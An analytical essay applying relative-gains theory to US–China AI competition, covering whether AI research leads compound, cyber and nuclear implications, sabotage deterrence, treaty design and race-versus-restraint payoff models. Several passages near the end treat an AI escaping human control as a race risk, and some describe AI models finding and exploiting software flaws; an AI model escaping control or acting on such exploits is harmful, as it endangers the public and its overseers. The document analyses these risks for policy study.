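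The deal brings in enough money for B to pay A unless the prize is worth more than 780. Above that, A would lose more than 30 of the prize, and B would have to pay more than the 20 that the deal brings in. B might find the rest of the money elsewhere. Otherwise it would have to promise A some of the prize later, and A has no more reason to trust that promise than a promise to keep the even split.

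In this example, relative gains block a deal only when the stake is large, the payment does not convert into power, and B cannot raise enough money at the start. This claim is much narrower than Grieco's.

Fearon suggests two reasons why states might fail to find a division that preserves their relative power. They may be holding out against each other over the split, in which case the relative-gains problem arises only if there is also a bargaining problem. Or they may be unsure how the gains will turn out and very averse to risk. Suppose states A and B each start with 50, and a deal will give 30 to one of them, with equal odds, and nothing to the other. Each gains 15 on average, but A will end up with either 80 or 50 out of 130, or about 62 or 38 per cent of the prize. A government that fears the second outcome may prefer to stay at a certain 50 per cent. Adjusting the expected gains may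 not help, because A objects to the uncertainty. This second reason seems more plausible for a new technology than for a tariff, whose effects officials can estimate from past trade.

### The war constraint

In 2018 Fearon returned to the subject with a model in which either side can attack at any time. He concluded that states can cooperate only as far as neither would gain by suddenly arming and attacking, a limit called the war constraint.

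*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) restates Fearon's payoffs and extends the model to cases where war breaks out. Each state has resources worth 1 in every period and spends *a* of that on arms. Arms bring no benefit in themselves, but they help to win a war. The states also dispute issues worth *v* per period, which they split evenly in peacetime. The winner of a war keeps its own resources, takes all the disputed issues, gains a further amount *b* from ruling the loser's territory, and no longer needs arms. The loser gets nothing from then on. The model spreads the cost of war, *c*, over all later periods.

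For a very patient state, only the long-run payoff per period matters. If the attacker wins with probability *p*, the state compares

peace: 1 − a + v/2

attack: p × (1 + b + v − c)

One year of heavy spending hardly affects either figure, so a patient state can put all its resources into weapons for a single period and attack before its rival responds.

Suppose, for illustration, that *v* is 0.4, *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.3. Defenders have an advantage, so an attacker needs three times the defender's arms for an even chance of winning. If the attacker spends all its resources on arms, its chance is 1/(1 + 3a), where *a* is the defender's spending. The states are negotiating a treaty that sets the same level of arms for both.

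| Arms level in the treaty | Payoff from peace | Chance that a surprise attack succeeds | Payoff from attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 45% | 0.73 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 62.5% | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 77% | 1.23 |

Both states would prefer a treaty at 0.1 to one at 0.2, since they would waste less on weapons. But at 0.1 each could do better by secretly arming and attacking, so the treaty would not hold. The deepest cut they can make is to 0.2, even though both are patient and neither cares how well the other does.

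A longer shadow of the future does not remove this limit. A state that eliminates its rival faces no retaliation from it, and a more patient attacker puts more weight on the future benefits of conquest. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* likewise notes that the standard game stops being a prisoner's dilemma once one player can eliminate the other.

In this model, a partner's gain can harm a state even if the partner never attacks or seizes anything. Suppose states A and B each spend 0.2 on arms, and a deal gives B technology that makes its weapons 50 per cent more effective. B's chance of winning with a surprise attack rises to about 71 per cent, and B would now do better by attacking than by keeping the peace. If B keeps spending 0.2, A must raise its own spending to 0.3 to deter it. The deal therefore costs A 0.1 in every period, and A should refuse it unless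 its own benefit is larger than that.

### Attack and defence

The limit on cooperation depends heavily on whether it is easier to attack or to defend. With the same numbers, the states could cut their arms to about 0.12 if an attacker needed four times the defender's arms for an even chance of winning, but would have to stay at 0.4 if it needed two and a half times. Below two and a half, no common level of arms would keep the peace, because a level high enough to deter an attack would use up so much that the states would prefer war to maintaining it.

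Bressler and colleagues include in this balance everything that helps an attacker or a defender, other than the amount of arms. Siege weapons shifted it towards attackers by making fortifications less useful. Germany also shifted it towards attackers before the Second World War by reorganising its tanks into divisions that could advance faster than the infantry. An agreement can therefore make a partner more dangerous without changing either side's stock of weapons, if it spreads a technology or method that favours attack.

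In Bressler and colleagues' model, states first become worse off as attack becomes easier, because they must spend more on arms and eventually fight. Surprisingly, states' welfare then starts to rise again, because wars become shorter and more decisive and the winner has no rival left to arm against. Bressler and colleagues give the example of Japan's unification around 1600, which ended more than a century of civil war. They stress that states are still best off when defence has a large advantage. They also warn that governments have often expected quick victories and got long wars instead, as Austria-Hungary did in Serbia in 1914 and Iraq did in Iran in 1980.

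These misjudgements matter for relative gains because a government acts on what it believes force can achieve. If it wrongly thinks attack is easy, it will fear gains that its partner could not use against it.

Bressler and colleagues also find that, in their model, extra arms improve a state's chances most when neither attack nor defence has the advantage. With equal arms and a neutral balance, an attacker wins half the time, and 10 per cent more arms raises its chance by about 2.4 percentage points under the illustration's formula. The same increase raises the attacker's chance from 10 per cent to only about 10.9 if defenders have a nine-to-one advantage, and from 90 to about 90.8 if attackers have it. A modest lead therefore helps least when attack is overwhelmingly easier. That is also when states have most reason to be afraid, but who attacks first then matters most.

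### More than two states

Powell's and Fearon's models each have two states. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepts that relative gains impede cooperation between two states but argues that the effect weakens as the number of states rises.

The payoff table for the AI training limit helps explain the first half of this claim. A state that cheats alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 1. Under Grieco's formula with k at 1, the cheater values this outcome at 4 + 3 = 7, because it counts its lead of 3 as a further gain. The minimum weight a state must put on next year's payoff for keeping the limit to be worthwhile then rises from one half to 0.8. With k at 2 it is 0.875, and as k grows it approaches 1, so that only a state that values next year's payoff almost as much as this year's would keep the limit.

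Snidal finds that relative gains matter less if the situation was not already a prisoner's dilemma. For example, two states might each get 4 from using a common technical standard, while a state that drops it alone gets 3 and leaves the other with 1. If both count only absolute gains, neither has a reason to drop the standard. Under Grieco's formula, dropping it is worth 3 + 2k, which is more than 4 only if k is above one half. A mild concern about relative gains therefore doesn't give either state a reason to drop the standard, but in a prisoner's dilemma it would make cooperation harder to sustain.

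Another invented example shows the effect of the number of states. A and B make a deal from which A gains 10 and B gains 14. If they are the only two states, A falls behind by 4. If there are five states and the other three gain nothing, A's four rivals gain 14 between them, an average of 3.5, so A moves ahead of the average by 6.5. Even with only one bystander, A moves ahead of the average by 3, because its two rivals gain an average of 7.

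Other states also change what A achieves by refusing. With only two states, A's refusal stops B from gaining, but with five, B may make the deal with C instead. A then gets nothing while its four rivals gain 24 between them, which puts A 6 behind their average. A state that cares about its position may need to join the deal to protect it.

France and Germany used this kind of pressure on Britain in the 1980s. When talks over the Single European Act stalled, they repeatedly raised the prospect of a free trade area between themselves. Fearon cites the case to show that a state holding out in talks with several others risks being excluded, which cannot happen when only two states are negotiating.

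But the average is a questionable measure, because A is still 4 behind B and may fear B far more than the other three. If A gives B more than about 71 per cent of the weight in its comparison, the weighted average of its rivals' gains exceeds 10 and A is behind again. A could easily weigh them like that if B were a powerful enemy and the other three were harmless neighbours. More harmless neighbours would not make A feel safer unless they drew its attention away from B or would help it against B.

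### The 1993 exchange

Grieco answered both models in a 1993 exchange with their authors. He charged that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument. The five-state example is open to the same charge, because treating all rivals alike excludes much of what realists worry about from the start.

Snidal's central result is that relative gains matter less as the number of states increases. According to Grieco and colleagues, he defended his analysis and supplied a further proof to show that this result did not depend on the assumptions Grieco disputed. But relative gains can matter less and still be enough to stop an agreement, particularly if one rival outweighs the rest. Snidal had already allowed for something like this in 1991, when he wrote that relative gains may affect the pattern of cooperation if a small number of states are the most central. A government might then choose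 its partners with its main rival in mind and cooperate freely with everybody else. How well this describes AI depends on how much countries other than the United States and China matter.

Grieco complained that Powell's model left out other sources of states' sensitivity to relative gains. Powell replied by discussing the merits of different assumptions about states' preferences and constraints.

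Many of the influences on k that Grieco listed in 1988 can be restated as constraints. States may be more sensitive to gaps with an old adversary because it is more likely to use force, and to gaps on security issues because those gains are easier to turn into capabilities. Grieco already makes this point about conversion when he says k should be higher if a partner can easily turn its payoff into capabilities. Status is harder to restate as a constraint, because a government that simply dislikes being second will object to a gap even when fighting is impossible, whatever the state of military technology.

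### Powell's later view

Powell (1993), in *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy*, went on to argue that the problem of absolute and relative gains is "superfluous". In the paper's model, two states repeatedly decide how to divide their resources between arms and the things they value, and whether to attack. Powell identifies conditions under which neither attacks. He also finds that one pair of peaceful payoffs is better for both states than any other, and that they can reach it with strategies that respond only to the present situation, rather than to past cheating and punishment as in tit for tat.

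States in the model buy arms because the other side might attack, not because they value guns for themselves or value being ahead. A rival's gain matters to them if it forces them to buy more, as A had to do when B's weapons improved. Once the model includes the decisions to arm and to attack, a separate relative-gains term explains nothing more.

Powell also concluded that anarchy has little if any significance distinctive to international politics. Fearon's account of civil wars is consistent with this, since factions inside one country can face the same commitment problem as states. Anarchy is also a poor explanation of why some deals fail and others succeed, since Canada and the United States lack a higher authority just as India and Pakistan do.

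Grieco's formula may still be a useful summary. Officials can rarely quantify a future dispute or the cost of a war, and "do not let this rival gain more" may be a reasonable rule when they can't. But it is risky to apply the rule in new circumstances. Someone who watched A when the prize was worth 130 would estimate A's k at 0.5 and expect A to accept the same deal next time. If the prize's value had since risen to 520, A would refuse.

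## What a lead in AI can be turned into

In Powell's model a rival's gain is dangerous when using force would be worthwhile, and in Snidal's the danger is greatest when there are few rivals. AI would most fully meet Powell's condition if a lead in it could become a decisive advantage, one large enough for the leader to impose its will on every rival. People who expect this usually argue that AI speeds up AI research, so a small lead grows, that a large lead brings military, cyber or economic superiority, and that the leader can use this superiority before anyone else catches up.

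### Whether a lead grows

The best evidence for the first step comes from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, had staff there for eleven weeks in 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the company's benchmark scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup, and attributed most of it to researchers' use of AI. It saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but was unsure of this.

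Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers speed up. Drawing on what remains, Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, with better AI producing still better AI, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment.

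There are several reasons to expect less. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power for experiments. Counting that extra compute separately cuts AI's share of the acceleration from METR's estimate of 80 per cent to less than half. Tadepalli uses a formula in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

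(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI had the same effect as quadrupling the research staff while compute stayed the same, progress would be about 2.1 times as fast. If compute also quadrupled, progress would be four times as fast. If this is right, a leader cannot widen its lead with its models alone, because it also needs chips to test the ideas they generate.

The doubling may also be a one-time jump. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous blogger, observes that OpenAI's models made a similar jump in 2024 with the arrival of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such jump until late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit later. When METR included every developer's models, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times the earlier pace, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates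 Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The scores also come from well-specified tasks, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI manages much shorter tasks in messy real work than benchmarks imply.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, reports how well the company's models predict unseen text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The measure is log-perplexity, and lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on the company's own code and GPT-4 about 0.91. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the published scores. In their fit, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that,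 about seven times as fast.

OpenAI attributes most of this to long-term research and investment in compute, and only a smaller part to automation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes the even more ordinary explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. The measure also misses progress from later stages of training. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because progress in those years came from these later stages. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, raises the same problem from Anthropic's side.

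One detail in OpenAI's account supports the case for a decisive advantage. OpenAI says its models suddenly began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a log-perplexity of about 0.76, and that it was not at all clear beforehand that such abilities would appear at that level. If abilities arrive in jumps, a country slightly ahead on a smooth measure such as log-perplexity may for a while be able to do something its rival cannot do at all.

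Even if one company really does accelerate, the capability gap widens only if the laggard doesn't speed up as well. Suppose the leader starts six months ahead, measured at the old pace of progress. The table shows where the two companies stand a year later.

| What happens during the year | Leader's lead, in months of progress at the old pace | How long ago the leader was where the laggard is now | Time the laggard needs to reach the leader's present level |
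|---|---|---|---|
| Neither speeds up | 6 | 6 months | 6 months |
| Only the leader doubles its pace | 18 | 9 months | 18 months |
| Both double their pace | 6 | 3 months | 3 months |

Published estimates of the gap usually give the figure in the third column. When only the leader speeds up, that figure understates how long the laggard will need to catch up. When both speed up, the gap in calendar time halves even though the difference between their models has not changed.

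### How far behind China is

The most common estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, which developers keep on their own computers. The gap between them is a rough guide to the gap between China and the United States, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match scores that the best closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

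Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that open-weight models lag further behind closed ones in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of hacking skills, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the general lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

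These figures differ partly because they measure different skills, and a laggard can be close in general ability while trailing in hacking. They also come from different months, and the measured lag drops when a strong open model appears, then grows until the next one, so an estimate from October and one from December can both be right. The choice of test also affects the result. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against using one fixed set of benchmarks for models of all ages, since every benchmark belongs to a particular era.

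None of these estimates covers unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October 2026, and these models now speed up its research. The gap between the best American and Chinese systems could therefore be wider than three months, unless Chinese companies are holding back equally strong ones.

An open-weight model may also be too large for most people to run. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware) notes that the recommended set-up for Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same series, uses 64 or more AI chips. The best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of the index Mozilla used, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. The need for so much hardware is a serious obstacle for a small company but hardly one for the Chinese state.

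A lead of three to seven months is too short for most military purposes, because the leader has to turn its lead into military capability before its rival catches up. New ships and aircraft take years to build, so a rival six months behind in AI design tools would have much the same tools long before the leader's first improved ship sailed. A short lead can matter more in software, where the leader can use a new way of breaking into computers on the day it works.

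### Cyber power

Anthropic gave 13 large American companies early access to Mythos Preview, a model that finds software flaws and writes working attacks on them, and barred Chinese companies from it. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* summarises a study that compared the 13 with 267 Chinese technology firms. The 13 went on to disclose about 120 per cent more flaws, or some 36 extra per firm each month. The gain shrinks to about 40 per cent when the 13 are compared with 26 large firms from outside China, and Anthropic chose which companies got access, so the security benefit of exclusive access may be smaller than the first estimate.

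The same article reports a test by the evaluation company Vals, in which models tried to break into simulated corporate networks. A restricted OpenAI model met about 81 per cent of the objectives, and an open-weight DeepSeek model met 73 per cent. On the harder network, where the models had to break into one company to reach another, the OpenAI model scored 27 out of 31 and the DeepSeek model scored 21. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with the DeepSeek model and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model, so an attacker with a fixed budget could make several attempts with the weaker model for each attempt with the stronger one.

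Laggards can also learn from the leader's security fixes. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an Epoch experiment in which GLM-5.3 analyzed fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users and found ways to attack the flaws they repair. It succeeded against six versions for about $1,000 each. But once users install such a fix, it protects Chinese computers as well as American ones, so a leader that publishes what it finds gives away part of its advantage, and one that wanted to use the flaws as a weapon would keep them secret.

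Even a large stock of secret flaws may not make another state give in. The political scientist Erik Gartzke argued in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) that cyberattacks usually do temporary damage and rarely change the balance of power unless armed force follows while the victim is weakened. An AI that could keep a country's power grid and communications down for months would weaken that argument. Nobody has shown that AI can do this, and a state could guard against such an attack by disconnecting its most important systems.

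### Economic power and adoption

The economic route to superiority is slower. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries rise by spreading a general-purpose technology, one with uses throughout the economy, and that inventing it first matters much less. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, then one of the most advanced industries. The United States still overtook the other powers economically, which Ding traces to the spread of machine tools and mass-production methods through many American industries, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. Japan's lead in parts of the electronics industry in the 1980s did not give it economic leadership either, because American businesses made wider use of computers.

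If AI follows that pattern, the country that trains the best model may gain less than a country whose hospitals, factories and ministries learn to use a slightly older model. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under President Biden, argued in January 2026 that adoption matters more than being first. On this view, a three-month lead at the frontier is worth very little. A gap in adoption could still shift the balance of power, but this would take decades, giving the country falling behind time to train people and change its policies.

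A weakness of the historical comparison is that AI agents might do some of the work of adopting AI, whereas companies needed years to retrain workers and rebuild factories to use machine tools. Naam's evidence suggests that agents are not close to doing most of this work, even inside AI companies, where adoption should be easiest. The comparison is also of little use for AI research, because a leader that uses AI mainly to build better AI only has to spread it through a few laboratories.

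### Nuclear weapons

A state with better software and a larger economy is still vulnerable to its rival's nuclear weapons. China can threaten to destroy American cities in reply to an attack, and as long as that threat is credible, using force against China risks enormous damage. By Powell's argument, relative gains should then matter little between the United States and China. A decisive advantage over China would therefore have to remove or neutralise its ability to retaliate.

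AI might help a state weaken a rival's nuclear deterrent by finding its missile launchers and submarines for a first strike, disabling the systems that carry the order to fire, or improving missile defence. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that accurate weapons and better sensors had already made nuclear forces easier to destroy. Faster analysis of satellite and sonar data would make them easier still to destroy.

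Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argue in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025) that AI is unlikely to end nuclear deterrence, because an attacker would have to succeed almost perfectly on its first attempt, in an operation it could never fully rehearse. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. On average, five would survive, and the chance of destroying all 100 would be about 0.6 per cent. To raise that chance to 90 per cent, the attacker would need about a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each launcher.

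That calculation treats each launcher as a separate problem, which favours the defender. If one flaw in a command network could disable every launcher, the attacker would need to succeed only once. This makes an attack on command systems the most worrying possibility, though the attacker would have to trust a secret method that it had never used against the real target. The defender can also add backup channels or build more launchers. Edward Geist argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI could help a state hide its forces and deceive an enemy's sensors, as well as help the enemy search.

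Much of the danger comes before any state can use AI to disarm a rival. A government that believes its rival will soon be able to do so may build more warheads, or plan to launch them at the first warning of an attack, even if that belief turns out to be wrong.

### Sabotage before the lead becomes usable

A state that fears a rival will gain a decisive advantage might act to prevent it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that this threat could keep the peace. If one state bid aggressively for dominance through AI, others would sabotage the project. They could begin with spying and covert interference in training runs, go on to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured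 destruction, and think it already describes the position of the major powers.

If the threat works, the third step in the argument for a decisive advantage fails, because no state can get far enough ahead to use its lead. A state would then have less to fear from a rival's progress, if its own spies and weapons could reach the rival's data centres.

The analogy with nuclear deterrence is weak in one important respect. Sabotage can't wait for an attack that everyone can see, as nuclear retaliation does. It has to be based on a judgment that a project is getting too close, which is hard to make from outside. METR spent eleven weeks inside a company that had invited it and could still only estimate that the pace was between 1.3 and 3 times the old one. A foreign intelligence service would usually know less. It could count data centres by satellite but could not detect a better training method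 that way. Publishing figures such as OpenAI's would help, but OpenAI acknowledges that they give competitors a clearer picture of where it stands.

The effects of sabotage may also be temporary. A spoiled training run delays developers by weeks if they still have their data and code, and a state that expects attacks can spread its work over many sites or move it underground. Bombing would do more damage, but it would mean attacking the territory of a nuclear power over something it had not yet done. The leading state may doubt that anyone would take that risk, so it may continue developing AI.

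Because of the commitment problem, the leader cannot reassure its rival with a promise, so the rival has a reason to strike while it still can. If Cotra's extrapolation is right, the rival would have less than a year to decide whether to strike.

### How many rivals there are

Computing power is heavily concentrated. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States, about 10 per cent to China, and the remaining 18 per cent or so to all other countries. These shares are based on where the chips are located, so chips that Chinese companies rent abroad are not counted as China's. The shares also change slowly compared with the total, since the capacity added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year.

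The American share of compute is seven times China's, yet the gap between them is only three months. By the formula Tadepalli uses, a country with seven times the research compute and equal labour would progress about 2.4 times as fast, so the gap should be widening quickly. The comparison is crude, because several American companies divide their country's total and use much of it to serve customers. But it suggests that followers benefit a good deal from the leader's work without needing as many chips, perhaps because a result is easier to reach once somebody has shown that it is possible. American compute would matter more in a contest over quantity, because with equally good models, the country with seven times the chips could run about seven times as many copies to write software or search for flaws.

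Several companies also share the American lead. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI were tied for first place on Epoch's general index in October 2026, with Google close behind. An American company that pulled ahead would have American competitors months behind it, and Washington could use the lead against another state only if the company cooperated or the government compelled it. China's government would also need its companies to cooperate or have to compel them, though it has more power over them.

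The contest to develop frontier models is close to a two-country one, and other states do little to soften it. Chinese and American officials who worry about who might turn an AI lead into power will think mainly of each other's country. More states matter in chipmaking and nuclear weapons. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print their finest patterns, so both could obstruct a country that was trying to pull ahead. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and a decisive advantage has to work against every rival. An American lead that somehow disarmed China would still leave Russia's arsenal, even though Russia hardly figures in the race to train models.

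### The beliefs that matter most

The invented prize that states A and B split evenly can show how much these beliefs change a decision. Suppose a deal is worth 10 to A but gives B a lead in AI. If B turns the lead into a decisive advantage, A loses its half of the prize. An official in A who gives each of the three steps an even chance, assuming the one before it has happened, puts the risk of that loss at one in eight. A should then refuse the deal if the prize is worth more than 160. In the earlier case, where B's gain only shifted the split slightly, A refused above 260. If the official gives each step a one in five chance, the risk falls to 0.8 per cent and A should refuse only if the prize is worth more than 2,500.

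Two officials can therefore read the same evidence about Anthropic's research or China's models and reach opposite conclusions about the same agreement. Relative gains matter most to an official who believes that AI progress will compound inside one country, that the result could defeat even a nuclear-armed rival, and that this would happen before the rival could notice and catch up. The belief about speed is especially important because a laggard with enough time could copy a model, hide its missiles or sabotage a project. An official who agrees with Ding would still watch how quickly China adopts AI, but could sign an agreement this year and correct a mistake in it later.

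## Why states resist limits on AI development

A government that expects an AI lead to matter in a future conflict will judge any limit by its effect on that lead. Even when two countries accept the same limit, it can narrow the gap between them or keep it constant for as long as the agreement lasts.

### How equal limits have unequal effects

Suppose the leading country has made 60 months of progress in AI and the laggard 53, a lead of seven months. The table shows where each would stand a year later under different rules.

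| Rule | Leader | Laggard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, both keep their present pace | 72 | 65 | 7 |
| No limit, only the leader doubles its pace | 84 | 65 | 19 |
| Freeze at today's levels | 60 | 53 | 7 |
| Common ceiling at 63 | 63 | 63 | 0 |

If a state is seven months behind the leader in AI, a freeze on development hurts it more than that gap suggests. Without a freeze, it would have the equivalent of the leader's current systems in seven months, but it can't develop them while the freeze lasts. For example, if the leader's AI can disable a power grid and the trailing state's can't, only the leader will have that ability until the freeze ends.

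The laggard may still want the freeze, because the alternative is no agreement. If it expects the leader to double its pace, the freeze saves it from a 19-month gap. The same expectation makes the leader reluctant, because the freeze would deny it 12 months of extra lead.

A common ceiling lets the laggard catch up. In the example, the leader reaches 63 in three months and has to stop, while the laggard reaches the same level in ten months. A leader that cares about its relative position will therefore prefer a freeze to a ceiling, and a laggard will usually prefer the ceiling.

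It is harder to say whom a cap on training compute would favour. If one country's training methods are three times as efficient as its rival's, then under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP it could train a model that the rival would need 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match. Without the cap, the rival could make up the difference by using more chips. American officials might fear such a cap more than Chinese officials would, because the United States has about seven times China's computing power yet leads by only a few months. The cap would remove some of the benefit of having more chips and leave China free to compete on methods.

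A limit on AI development would not remove all of the advantage of having more chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a country with more chips could run more AI researchers and improve its algorithms faster. They suggest also capping the total computing power in each country's data centres, which governments could check by tracking chip sales. A cap on what models can do would equalise the two sides more directly, but it would need tests that a government could not cheat. The country with more chips could also still run more copies of an equally good model.

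### The Washington Naval Treaty

Governments have openly negotiated their relative strength before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total battleship tonnage of five powers. The United States and the British Empire could each have 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy could each have 175,000 tons.

Japan had asked for 70 per cent of the American figure and got 60. The difference mattered because, according to David Evans and Mark Peattie's history *Kaigun* (1997), Japanese planners assumed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific would need about one and a half times the defender's strength. The American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of Japan's at 70 per cent and 1.67 times at 60 per cent.

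Japan accepted partly because the United States and Britain promised not to build new bases or fortifications on many of their western Pacific islands. The promise left the gap in tonnage unchanged, but without those bases the American navy would find it harder to use its extra ships against Japan. Ordinary bargaining also mattered, since American codebreakers had read Tokyo's instructions to its delegates and knew that Japan would settle for 60 per cent.

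The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows that rivals can agree on unequal limits, but also how such limits break down. It capped the size of each cruiser but not the number, so navies shifted their competition to cruisers. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave, and the limits expired two years later.

A ratio for AI would be harder to agree on than one for navies. The American naval proposal in 1921 started from existing fleets, which by American reckoning were already close to 5:3. The United States leads China by about 7:1 in AI computing power. To reach 5:3, the United States would have to give up more than three quarters of its AI chips, or China would have to more than quadruple its own. Under a treaty that fixed the ratio at 7:1, China would have to accept inferiority on the measure where it is furthest behind.

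*A theory of international technology regulation* (2025) proposes that uncertainty about a new technology, together with states' unequal capacities, prevents robust agreements early on. If negotiators don't know whether chips or algorithms will matter more in ten years, they can't judge what ratio of limits between states would be fair.

### A race that endangers both sides

So far the only consequence of refusing a limit has been a continued race. Many proposals for restraint assume that a race could also end in a disaster for everyone, such as a war or an AI that escapes human control.

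In an invented example, winning the race is worth 100 to a state, losing it is worth 20, and a disaster is worth nothing. An agreement gives each side 60 and leaves a 2 per cent risk of disaster, so it is worth 0.98 × 60 = 58.8. The leader has a 70 per cent chance of winning a race. If a race carries a 20 per cent risk of disaster, it is worth this much to the leader:

0.8 × (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20) = 60.8

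| | Race with 20% disaster risk | Race with 30% disaster risk | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader (70% chance of winning) | 60.8 | 53.2 | 58.8 |
| Laggard (30% chance of winning) | 35.2 | 30.8 | 58.8 |

The leader races when the risk is 20 per cent but accepts the agreement when it is 30 per cent, switching at about 22.6 per cent. The laggard accepts in both cases. It would accept even if racing were perfectly safe, because a safe race is worth only 44 to it, less than the agreement. A laggard's support for limits is therefore poor evidence of how dangerous it thinks AI is.

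At 20 per cent the two sides could still reach a deal by changing the split. If the leader got 63 and the laggard 57, the agreement would be worth 61.7 to the leader and 55.9 to the laggard, and both would accept. By Fearon's strict standard this is a bargaining problem, because there is a split that both prefer to racing.

No deal can satisfy both sides if each is optimistic about winning. Suppose each gives itself a 70 per cent chance. At 20 per cent risk, each would need slightly more than 62 from an agreement, or more than 124 in total, and there is only 120 to divide. The real situation may be similar. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

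### Whether a shared danger settles the matter

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the dangers of racing to superintelligence should make restraint attractive to both countries. They begin with the premises of those who want to race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage and that states put their survival first. If both are true, a state has to get past three dangers to win. A rival that is about to lose has reason to attack the winner's data centres. An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its owner if it escaped control. If it stayed under control, the few people who ran it would have enormous power over their own country.

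Katzke and Futerman model the choice between racing and holding back as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to hold back unless it expects the other to race. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, then holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is better whenever *p* is above one in nine. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

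That conclusion depends on mutual restraint being worth much more than racing alone. If mutual restraint were worth 3 and racing alone 2.5, with the other payoffs unchanged, a state would need to be at least two-thirds sure that its rival would show restraint before doing so itself.

Another example shows how a government can take the risk of extinction seriously and still race to build superintelligence. The United States believes there is a 10 per cent chance that its own superintelligence will escape control and threaten human survival, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. A government that puts its own survival first regards extinction and Chinese domination as equally bad, so it races because that carries the lower risk. An agreement would change its decision only if it reduced the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 per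 cent.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the first country to build human-level AI could dominate the rest, partly because rivals could steal the model or sabotage the project. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both states hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. After they add the risks and reduce the value of winning, racing alone is worth 3 and mutual racing 1, while the other payoffs stay the same. A state still does better by racing if its rival races, but it no longer gains by racing if its rival holds back.

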